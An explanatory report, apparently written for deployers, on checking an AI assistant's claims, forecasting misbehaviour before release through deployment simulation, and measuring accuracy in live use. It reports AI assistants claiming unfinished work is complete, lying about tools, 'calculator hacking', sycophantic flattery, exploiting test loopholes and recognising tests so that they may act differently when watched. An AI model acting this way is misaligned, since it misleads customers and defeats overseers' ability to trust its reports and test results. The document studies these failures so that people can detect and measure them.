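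Even if the assistant had opened all 12 documents, the insurer couldn't tell from the log whether any of them excludes the leak. That depends on what the documents mean, so the insurer has to measure how often the assistant answers such questions correctly, as it does for claim A.

Checking each statement won't catch everything the assistant leaves out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) uses questions to compare how much someone can learn about a task from the agent's report and from the record of its work. The insurer could do the same with a question such as "Which documents are still unopened?" If the answer is in the log but not in the message, the assistant has left out something the customer may need.

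### Software, AI checkers and human reviewers

Ordinary software can check the first three statements in the table, because each has an entry in a database or log. The insurer may need another AI model to find statements in open-ended text and match them to records.

The evidence on AI checkers is mixed. Yang and colleagues built one on GPT-6 Astra and gave it a list of common kinds of misreporting to look for. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in real coding reports, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model without the list caught 60%. Astra had helped build the checker, and the researchers warn that their labels may share some of its errors.

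Advani's AI judges did much worse. None had an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, at telling false success from real success in the customer-service conversations. Giving them the full task specification didn't help. They tended to label a conversation a success if it ended with a confident message, whether or not the task had succeeded.

These judges were older models and had to give one verdict on the whole task instead of checking each claim, which may explain much of the difference. Advani also trained a simple program to recognise word patterns typical of false success. When it flagged 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best AI judge. Half of its alarms were false, and it needs labelled examples from each new business. It is therefore better for choosing conversations to review than for correcting messages automatically.

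For complicated tasks, a person may need to trace an agent's conclusions back to the evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that runs beside an agent and copies its messages, commands and results. The tool then builds a map linking each conclusion to the files and checks behind it. In one example, an agent added a function to a software library and reported one passing test run. The map showed which tests had checked which parts of the function, so a reviewer could see how much of it the test run covered.

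The copied records come directly from the session, but an AI model draws the links between them and may get them wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore call the map an aid to auditing and keep the original records one click away. They present two examples and don't measure whether reviewers catch more errors with the map than without it.

### Letting software state the scope

For claim B, the insurer's document service can print the count, so the insurer doesn't need these more complicated tools. If the model writes "I have read your whole file" anyway, a filter can remove the sentence or hold the message until the log shows that the claim is true.

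"Opened" should mean that the full text reached the model, as in the rewritten claim B. Under OverclaimBench's lenient test, one line from each document would have been enough for "12 of 12".

The insurer may also be able to make the claim true. If the 12 documents are short enough, its software can pass all of them to the model at the start of the conversation, instead of relying on the model to open each one. The insurer still needs the log, because a file may be damaged or a new document may arrive during the conversation.

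The same comparison works on old conversations. For each time the system said it had read a customer's whole file, software can check the statement against the document logs from that period, without sampling or human graders. If the logs don't go back that far, the insurer can't establish how many of those statements were true.

### Claims about what the system is

The assistant may also make claims about itself that a deployer can't verify from any record of its work, such as "I am a licensed adviser", "I run on GPT-6 Astra" or "I don't keep your messages".

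Suppose two insurers use the same model with the same instructions, but one deletes conversations after 30 days and the other keeps them for seven years. The model receives no information about either retention period, so a customer who asks how long her messages are kept is as likely to get a particular answer from one insurer as from the other. The answer she gets is therefore not evidence of which period applies to her messages.

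The insurer could add the retention period to the instructions, and the assistant would usually repeat it correctly. But the evidence would still be the setting in the insurer's database. If someone changed the setting and forgot to update the instructions, the assistant would keep giving the old period.

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a licensed adviser" | An entry in the official register | Whether the licensed person or firm is the one giving this advice |
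| "I run on GPT-6 Astra" | The configuration record and the contract with the provider | Whether the provider is in fact running that model, which needs separate proof |
| "We delete your messages after 30 days" | Retention settings and contracts with every company that receives the messages | Whether the deletion works, including in backups |
| "Nobody trains AI on your messages" | The contract and the account settings at the provider | Whether the provider keeps to them |

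A contract shows what the provider promised and an account setting shows what the insurer asked for, but neither shows what happened to a particular message. The insurer can test its own systems by sending a distinctive sentence from a test account and searching the main database and backups for it on day 31. It usually can't search the provider's computers, so for those it has to rely on the contract and any independent audit.

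The test also has to include every company that handles the messages. The insurer might delete its own copy on time while a firm it pays to monitor errors keeps another for a year. "We delete your messages after 30 days" would then be false, even though the insurer's own database passed the test.

A false claim of status may come from the insurer's own instructions. If they begin "You are Emma, a senior adviser with 20 years' experience", the assistant may repeat this to a customer who asks about its qualifications. The insurer should remove such descriptions. Someone who has checked the register, the settings and the contracts should write fixed answers to questions about identity, licences and data, and software should deliver them.

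## What tests before release show about live behaviour

Suppose the insurer wants to replace release 4.2 of its assistant with release 5.0, which runs on a newer model. No customer has used the new release, so the insurer has no logs to check and has to estimate from tests how it will behave. Results from tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evaluation gap" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

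### Where the gap comes from

Test prompts differ from what people ask. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that organisations have time to test only some of the tasks a system will face, and real tasks are usually more complex and varied. Safety tests are unrepresentative on purpose. OpenAI, for example, keeps a set of "challenging prompts", real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.1 gave an unsafe response to 29.4% of the set's harassment prompts. In ordinary use, about 0.07% of its replies contained harassment, so the test rate was roughly 400 times the live rate.

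The test rate and the live rate don't always rise and fall together, so a deployer can't reliably correct for that difference. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate of unsafe responses to challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the live rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. This is the domain mismatch that *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* warns about, and it also affected Workado's 98% figure.

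Tests also tend to leave out tools, or to include only tools that always work. The insurer's document service might return all 12 documents at once in a test, but in live use it may time out or return an old version of a policy that the customer changed an hour ago. Models often misbehave after such unexpected failures.

Users change too, partly in response to the system. If the assistant handles simple questions well, customers may start asking it about the complicated cases they used to phone about. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that people find uses nobody intended, citing Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users quickly steered into posting offensive messages.

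Many tests consist of one question and one answer, but a customer asking about a wet ceiling may send fifteen messages. If the assistant makes a mistake in its second reply, the model generates the third from text that includes that mistake, and the customer may build on it too. A tester who grades only first replies will miss errors that develop this way.

Finally, a model may be able to tell that it is being tested and respond differently as a result.

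### A sepsis alarm and a flattering chatbot

The best-known case is a model from Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals. The model raised an alarm when a patient seemed to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUROC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

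The model raised an alarm in 6,971 of those stays. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis and missed the other 1,709, so about one alarm in eight was correct. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, so doctors had already acted on most of the cases it found.

*RISED* (2026), a proposal for testing medical AI, treats this as the standard example of tests that failed to reveal problems in real use, and notes that Epic revised the model in 2022 and 2023. The paper also cites Shah and colleagues (2019), who argue that accuracy doesn't measure whether a system will improve care. Even if Epic's figure had held up in Michigan, the hospital could not have learned from it how many patients the alarm would help.

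In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after everyone had received it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed even their bad ideas. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the tests it ran before release generally looked good. It had also compared a small group of users who had the update with people on the old version, and the results suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

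The trial used real users' conversations, so unrepresentative prompts can't explain this failure. It measured whether users liked the replies, and people often like flattery. OpenAI has since said that it will stop a release because of testers' concerns even if the numbers look good.

### Deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI now uses alongside its older tests. Deployment simulation replays real past conversations with a new model before release, to forecast how often it will misbehave. It has five steps:

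1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for grading each kind of misbehaviour, then count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
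5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a customer asks release 4.2 about a leak, gets an answer, and then asks whether her carpet is covered too. The simulation would keep the conversation up to and including the carpet question and have release 5.0 answer it.

OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, and made similar predictions for earlier GPT-5 models after the fact. The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before release, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered a revised set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results.

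They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used the challenging prompts to predict whether a rate would rise or fall. The other used the previous model's rates as its predictions.

The simulation predicted the direction of change well. Only 13 live rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods disagreed. Three of those five concerned extremist content, which the challenging prompts never produced from any of the models, so they couldn't indicate a direction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation got 20 of 27 directions right and the challenging prompts got 16.

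It also forecast the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or about 7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 (1 would be perfect) on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100.

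That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's correlation, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.88. Using the previous model's rates as the prediction gives about 0.87.

A direct comparison of the two methods came out similarly. The simulation was closer than the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. A few examples show why:

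| Misbehaviour (rate per 100,000 replies) | Previous model, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

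The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the previous model's rate. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and the live rate turned out to be 21 times the forecast. (In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as though it had searched for something.)

The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed by less. A deployer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much, so it can't choose the better method for each one. It can still use a large predicted change as a reason to investigate before release.

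Searching the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour may be just as useful as the forecasts. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before that model's release. However, the researchers showed this only after the release, and for one fairly common behaviour. The method is much weaker for rare behaviours, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure any that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

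### Whose conversations OpenAI used

OpenAI ran this study on its own models, with its own graders and traffic. The ChatGPT conversations came only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and conversations from employees and ChatGPT Enterprise customers. They also left out everything that came through the API, which other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models.

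The results don't directly cover systems like an insurer's assistant, which would normally use the API. The data would also have left out a customer who sent ChatGPT a photo of her ceiling. The method may work as well for an insurer, or better, since its customers ask about fewer subjects, but someone would have to test this.

The same graders produced both the forecasts and the live rates. If a grader misses half of all harassment, it will probably miss about half in both simulation and live use, and the forecast will still look accurate. A close match therefore shows that the simulation resembles live use, but the true rate could be quite different from both numbers. Correcting for the grader's mistakes requires a separate check against human labels.

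### Why some forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users' conversations have changed since the sample was taken. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error after GPT-5.4's release.

To measure the effect of the environment, the researchers took real conversations with GPT-5.4 and had the same model rewrite the last reply in the simulation. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference in the rate of misbehaviour had to come mainly from the simulation. To measure the effect of the conversations, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to two sets of conversations, one from its own users and one from users of GPT-5.2.

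Differences between the simulation and live use caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without them, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software generated replies differently from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so an accurate forecast may have been lucky.

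Changes in the conversations were usually a smaller problem, but they weren't negligible. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the live rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI changing the model's instructions. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think it would have been better to use the most recent ones.

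Tools are harder to simulate. Testers can't let an unreleased coding agent delete real files just to find out whether it would, and copying every outside system it might touch is often impossible. OpenAI instead uses a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator writes what the command would have returned.

The researchers tested the simulator with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a GPT-5.4 judge the real and simulated endings of a session and asked which was real. When the simulator worked on its own, the judge picked the simulated ending as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that point in the session, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. With these aids, the judge picked the simulated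 ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions this way, it also misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones. This match is encouraging, but the researchers had refined the simulator over eight rounds to fool this judge. They also had the complete code for each session, which many deployers wouldn't have. The paper gives forecasts for the coding agent's next model, GPT-5.5, but doesn't report how they compared with live use.

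### A public version for outsiders

An outside evaluator can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations but can instead use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its makers gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by giving free access to older OpenAI models to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Williams's team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

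Rates estimated from WildChat differed from the live rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly indicated which of two models would have the higher live rate 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for choosing a model.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, look at where WildChat fails. Its conversations are short. About two thirds have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour than for the rest. These six involve using tools and carrying out tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming work the model hadn't done, and they matter most for claim B. An evaluator would learn very little from WildChat about how often an assistant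 falsely says it has read a file.

Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because providers seldom show them the model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the reply sounds surer than the reasoning.

They also used WildChat to rank models from four companies by how often an OpenAI model, acting as judge, found something wrong with their replies. For the 11 models in both rankings, the order almost matched that from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's replies. The rankings may also agree because both methods mostly detect ordinary faults, such as invented facts, rather than the serious ones Petri was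 built to find.

### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams's team showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

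GPT-5.2 seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The researchers gave it finished transcripts and asked it directly, so this doesn't show that a model in the middle of a test would notice, without being asked, that it was being tested.

The researchers searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while doing the tasks. They found reasoning about graders or oversight in 62% to 76% of cases in tests of misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. They found explicit statements that someone was testing the model's alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of the test cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. All the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

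*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside OpenAI, asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The task was harder than in OpenAI's comparison, probably because the transcripts of real use were more varied and included many coding sessions.

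Li and colleagues also found that every model they asked tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, which complicates deployment simulation. The difference remained after other models rewrote up to nine of the last messages. OpenAI's comparison avoided this problem because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. An insurer that switched to another company's model would be replaying conversations partly written by the old model, and it shouldn't assume that the new model would rate them as equally realistic.

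A model may also register the difference without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose internal activity researchers can read, and found in each a pattern that separated test questions from ordinary chat with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to 1,000 questions from an honesty test contained no sign that the model had recognised the test. How strongly a question triggered the pattern was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test. Searching a model's reasoning for the word "test" and finding nothing therefore does not show that the model failed to recognise one.

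That AUROC comes from the best of many layers in each model, and at some layers the pattern did worse than chance. It may also partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and chat messages. A control with random patterns makes chance a less likely explanation.

### From recognition to changed behaviour

None of these studies shows how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. A model could recognise a test and still behave as it would otherwise. Li and colleagues measure only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether the models would do so unprompted or act on it.

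Several findings give reason to take this possibility seriously. Heidari and colleagues found that strengthening the internal pattern for "test" made some models mention being tested more often, so the pattern can influence what a model writes. Li's team cites earlier experiments in which similar interventions changed safety-relevant behaviour. In the OpenAI study, an AI judge found that thoughts about being tested influenced GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. Anthropic reported that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being evaluated.

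A model might behave better in a test because it detects that it is being watched, or worse because it detects that nothing real is at stake. It might also exploit loopholes in the test, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. A deployer therefore can't correct a test result with a fixed adjustment, such as assuming that live behaviour is always 20% worse.

The insurer can check for a difference directly by taking 500 questions whose answers it knows, writing each one both as an exam question and as a customer would type it, and comparing the assistant's accuracy on the two versions. If the assistant gets 98% right in exam form and 93% in customers' words, it might be recognising the exam questions as a test, or the customers' wording might be harder to understand. In either case, the 93% figure is the better guide to live use.

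### How a deployer can make and check a forecast

A deployer whose system is already in use has its own customers' conversations to draw on, which most outside evaluators lack. To forecast how accurately release 5.0 will answer questions about policies (claim A), the insurer starts with 2,000 policy questions drawn at random from the last few weeks. It confirms that its privacy terms allow this use, removes names and addresses, and records which conversations it has excluded. If it leaves out everyone who sent a photo, for example, the forecast doesn't cover those customers.

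Next, the deployer prepares the tools. The test version of the document service should return each customer's documents as they stood on the day of the conversation, and fail as often as the real one does. Any action that affects the outside world, such as sending a damage report, should go to a dummy system. The test should use the same instructions, filters and software settings that customers will get.

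The insurer then replays the questions with both releases. It already knows release 4.2's live error rate, so it can use that release to check the simulation. Suppose release 4.2 made 20 errors in 2,000 graded live answers and makes 22 in the replay. The simulation is then close enough to use. If it made 60 in the replay, the insurer would need to find out what was wrong with the simulation before trusting any forecast for release 5.0.

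Before anyone sees the new answers, the insurer freezes the grading rule, including the instructions for any AI grader. Staff grade the answers without knowing which release produced them. A grader can find only the faults someone has defined, and OpenAI's graders in April 2025, for example, weren't looking for flattery. The insurer therefore also has a few experienced employees read about a hundred of the new answers without a checklist.

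Suppose release 5.0 makes 12 errors, or 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 1.0%. The insurer records this forecast in a file that nobody can change, along with the date, the release number, the sample and the grading rule. It also records a second forecast, that the error rate will stay at release 4.2's 1.0%. On average, OpenAI's simulation was no better than assuming that rates would stay the same, so the insurer should check whether its own simulation is. It also decides in advance what it will do if the live rate is much higher than forecast.

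The replay covers only one reply at a time. Continuing with the customer's original next message doesn't work well, because she was responding to release 4.2. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts, though that may not hold for an assistant that guides people through a long claim. The insurer can cover longer conversations by first giving release 5.0 to a small share of customers and grading whole conversations, as well as asking whether customers were satisfied.

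One to three weeks after the full release (the period OpenAI used), staff grade 2,000 random live answers under the same rule. Suppose they find 50 errors, or 2.5%. This is four times the forecast, and the evidence no longer supports claim A's figure of at least 98%.

To find the cause, the insurer repeats OpenAI's comparison by replaying these 2,000 new questions with release 5.0 in the simulation. If the release makes about 50 errors there too, customers are asking harder questions than before. If it makes only 14, something in the live environment is causing the extra errors. Perhaps release 5.0 requests all 12 documents at the same moment and the real document service rejects some of the requests, which never happened with the saved copies in the simulation.

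The insurer fixes the document service, adds the same limit to the simulation, and keeps the failed forecast on file with the others. After several releases, it will know how far off its forecasts tend to be. If they have often been wrong by a factor of two, a forecast of 0.6% means the live rate could easily be 1.2%. An insurer that has made only one forecast has no such record and should allow for larger errors.

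## Measuring reliability in live use

To find out how accurate the assistant is with customers, the insurer has to grade answers that customers received. Suppose it has repaired the document service and runs the repaired version, release 5.1, from October to December. During that time the assistant answers roughly 300,000 questions about what the policy covers. The insurer wants to know whether at least 98% of those answers are correct, the rate stated in claim A.

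### Drawing and grading the sample

The insurer first decides what to count. Claim A is about answers, so the unit is one answer to one question about cover. The share of whole conversations without errors would be lower. If a conversation contains four answers, each with a 96.5% chance of being right, and errors are independent, about 87% of conversations are free of errors.

Grading 250 whole conversations with four answers each would be convenient, but it would provide less information than grading 1,000 answers from separate conversations, because a misunderstanding in the first answer often spoils the next three. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers per conversation and r is the correlation between answers in the same conversation. If r is 0.3, the 1,000 answers contain about as much information as 526 independent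 ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, handles a similar problem by resampling whole papers to calculate its intervals. The insurer mostly avoids the problem by drawing answers one at a time from the whole quarter.

Every eligible answer must have the same chance of selection. The insurer's software lists every message the assistant sent, including those in conversations that customers abandoned, and picks from the list at random. If one message in three answers a question about cover, the software draws about 3,000 messages, and the graders set aside those that don't. A program could sort the messages before the draw, but if it failed to recognise oddly worded questions, the sample would miss some of the answers most likely to be wrong. The software also takes the same share of each day's messages, because taking the same number would give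 an answer sent on a quiet Sunday a higher chance of selection than one sent on the Monday after a storm.

Two experienced employees then grade each answer against the policy wording. They don't see each other's verdicts, the release number, the assistant's stated confidence or the customer's rating.

Suppose they agree on 970 of the 1,000 answers. This overstates how consistently they judge answers, because most answers are right, and two people who approved nearly everything would also agree most of the time. Both employees mark the same 25 answers wrong, and only one of them marks another 30 wrong, so they agree on fewer than half of the 55 answers that either marked wrong. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), is about 0.61.

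A third employee settles the 30 disagreements and finds 10 of the answers wrong. That makes 35 errors in 1,000 answers, or 96.5% accuracy. The insurer should also report the disagreements, because accuracy would have been 97.5% if the third employee had passed all 30 answers and 94.5% if she had failed them all.

Experts in other fields disagree more. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more. In such a field, disagreement between graders could easily matter more than sample size.

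### What 965 correct answers support

The measured accuracy is 96.5%. For a confidence interval, the insurer can use the Wilson method, which Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends for right-or-wrong grades after comparing methods in simulations. If p is the share of correct answers, n is the number graded, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

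(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 965 correct answers out of 1,000, the Wilson range is about 95.2% to 97.5%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same range here but fails when there are few errors. If 50 out of 50 answers are correct, it gives a range of 100% to 100%, which is wrong because 50 answers can't prove the assistant perfect. The Wilson range is 93% to 100%.

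The whole interval lies below 98%, so the insurer can't publish claim A with that figure. It can publish "at least 95%", because the lower end of the interval is above 95%. The insurer may choose this figure after seeing the result, since the interval supports any threshold up to its lower end. But it may not keep grading new samples until it gets a result it likes and then publish that one.

The 95% figure depends on how the third employee marked the 30 disputed answers. If she had marked them all wrong, the measured accuracy would have been 94.5%, which would not have supported that figure. The 98% figure would have been unsupported however she marked them.

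The result describes only that quarter's answers. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from "generalized accuracy".

A larger sample would probably not have supported the 98% claim, because the assistant wasn't accurate enough. If its true accuracy were 99%, about 1,000 labels would usually be enough. Under the 5% test described earlier, the insurer can allow at most 12 errors in 1,000 answers. A system that is 99% accurate makes 10 on average and passes about 79% of the time. Researchers call this chance of passing the power of the test, and often aim for 80%. A system closer to the threshold needs a much larger sample. At a true accuracy of 98.5%, the insurer would need about 4,400 labels for the same power.

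### Why easier data give the wrong number

Grading 1,000 answers this way takes about 165 hours of staff time. The insurer already has other data that would cost almost nothing to use. Suppose these data look as follows, while the true accuracy is 96.5%:

| Data | What the insurer finds | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 90 complaints about wrong answers, out of 300,000 answers | 99.97% |
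| Ratings | 10,800 thumbs-up out of 12,000 ratings | 90% |
| Escalated cases | 1,800 wrong answers among the 9,000 that customers took to staff | 80% |
| Customers who let staff read their conversations | A random sample of their answers | 97.5% |

At 96.5% accuracy, about 10,500 of the quarter's answers are wrong, so 90 complaints represent fewer than 1% of them. Most of the customers who received wrong answers don't know they have anything to complain about. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor AI in health, and the same is probably true here.

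A customer rating an answer can tell whether it is clear and welcome, but she usually can't tell whether it is correct, because she asked about something she didn't know. If the assistant wrongly says that her flood damage is covered, she may give it a thumbs-up. Few customers rate answers, and those who do may not be typical. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on expert workshops and published research, records a participant's warning that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

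The escalated cases are useful for finding out what kinds of errors the assistant makes, but not for estimating how often it makes them. They overstate its error rate because customers tend to take doubtful answers to staff. They also miss most of the errors, since the 9,000 cases contain only 1,800 wrong answers. The other 8,700 wrong answers went to customers who had no reason to ask anyone else.

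Customers who agree to let staff read their conversations may differ from those who don't. In this example, 60% agree and receive correct answers 97.5% of the time, compared with 95% for everyone else. A larger sample of consenting customers would only bring the insurer's estimate closer to 97.5%. If the insurer knew nothing about the other 40%, the accuracy for all customers could be anywhere from 58.5% to 98.5%.

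### Groups that an average can hide

Even a random sample can be too small to reveal a serious problem with one type of question. Suppose 5% of the questions are about floods. A sample of 1,000 would include about 50 of them, and if 43 of those answers were correct, the confidence interval for accuracy on flood questions would run from about 74% to 93%. The insurer couldn't tell whether flood answers were nearly as good as the rest or much worse.

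Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the answers into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. The insurer grades 500 flood answers and 500 others:

| Questions | Share of all answers | Correct out of 500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 5% | 435 | 87% |
| Everything else | 95% | 485 | 97% |

Adding up the correct answers gives 920 out of 1,000, or 92%. This is too low, because flood questions make up half the sample but only 5% of real questions. The insurer has to weight each group by its share of real questions: 0.05 × 87% + 0.95 × 97% = 96.5%.

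The insurer now knows that its flood answers are about 84% to 90% accurate. In exchange, the margin on its overall figure has grown from about 1.1 percentage points either way to about 1.4. It should decide before drawing the sample which of the two figures matters more.

An average accuracy of 96.5% is little help to a customer whose house has flooded. The insurer could publish the assistant's accuracy on flood questions beside the average, or have staff answer flood questions and exclude them from claim A.

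Deployers need to compare reliability across groups of customers as well as groups of questions. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, expects AI financial products to give consistent outputs to different users, including when demographic information varies. An insurer that doesn't record customers' first language can still test for some differences by having people with limited English rewrite 300 real questions and comparing the system's accuracy on both versions.

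The more groups the insurer examines, the more likely it is to find one that looks poorly served just by chance. If it tested 20 equally well-served groups at the 5% significance level, it would get one false alarm on average. It should therefore grade a fresh sample from any group that looks poorly served before deciding that the problem is real. If a wrong answer could injure someone, it should act before grading the fresh sample.

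### Correcting an AI grader's count

An AI grader can grade far more answers than two employees can. Suppose the insurer uses one to grade a random sample of 20,000 answers, including the 1,000 that its employees have graded. The AI grader flags 1,000 of the 20,000 as wrong, or 5.0%. Sampling error alone gives a narrow interval of 4.7% to 5.3%.

That interval is misleading because the grader also makes mistakes. It flagged 28 of the 35 answers that the employees found wrong, a sensitivity of 80%. It marked 945 of the 965 correct answers as correct, a specificity of about 98%.

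These two figures allow the insurer to correct the count. The flagged answers consist of real errors that the grader caught and correct answers that it flagged by mistake. If f is the share it flags, e the true error rate, s its sensitivity and c its specificity, then:

f = s × e + (1 − c) × (1 − e)

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, solving this for the true rate gives:

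e = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the insurer, that is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.78, or about 3.8%. This means 769 of the 20,000 answers are real errors. The grader flags about 615 of them and about 385 correct answers, for a total of 1,000 flags.

The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on imperfect tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that it assumes the grader does better than random guessing. If a grader flagged right and wrong answers equally often, s + c − 1 would be zero and the formula would be undefined.

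A small mistake about specificity can change the insurer's conclusion:

| Specificity | Corrected error rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| 98% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| 99% | 5.1% | 94.9% |

The grader cleared 945 of 965 correct answers, so its true specificity could be anywhere from about 96.8% to 98.7%. As specificity rises across that range, the corrected accuracy falls from about 97.7% to 95.3%, so the claim of "at least 95%" still holds, but only narrowly. Sensitivity matters less. If the grader caught 70% or 90% of errors instead of 80%, the corrected error rate would be 4.4% or 3.4%. Specificity matters more because correct answers outnumber wrong ones by about 25 to 1, so a small change in how often the grader flags correct answers produces many more or fewer false alarms.

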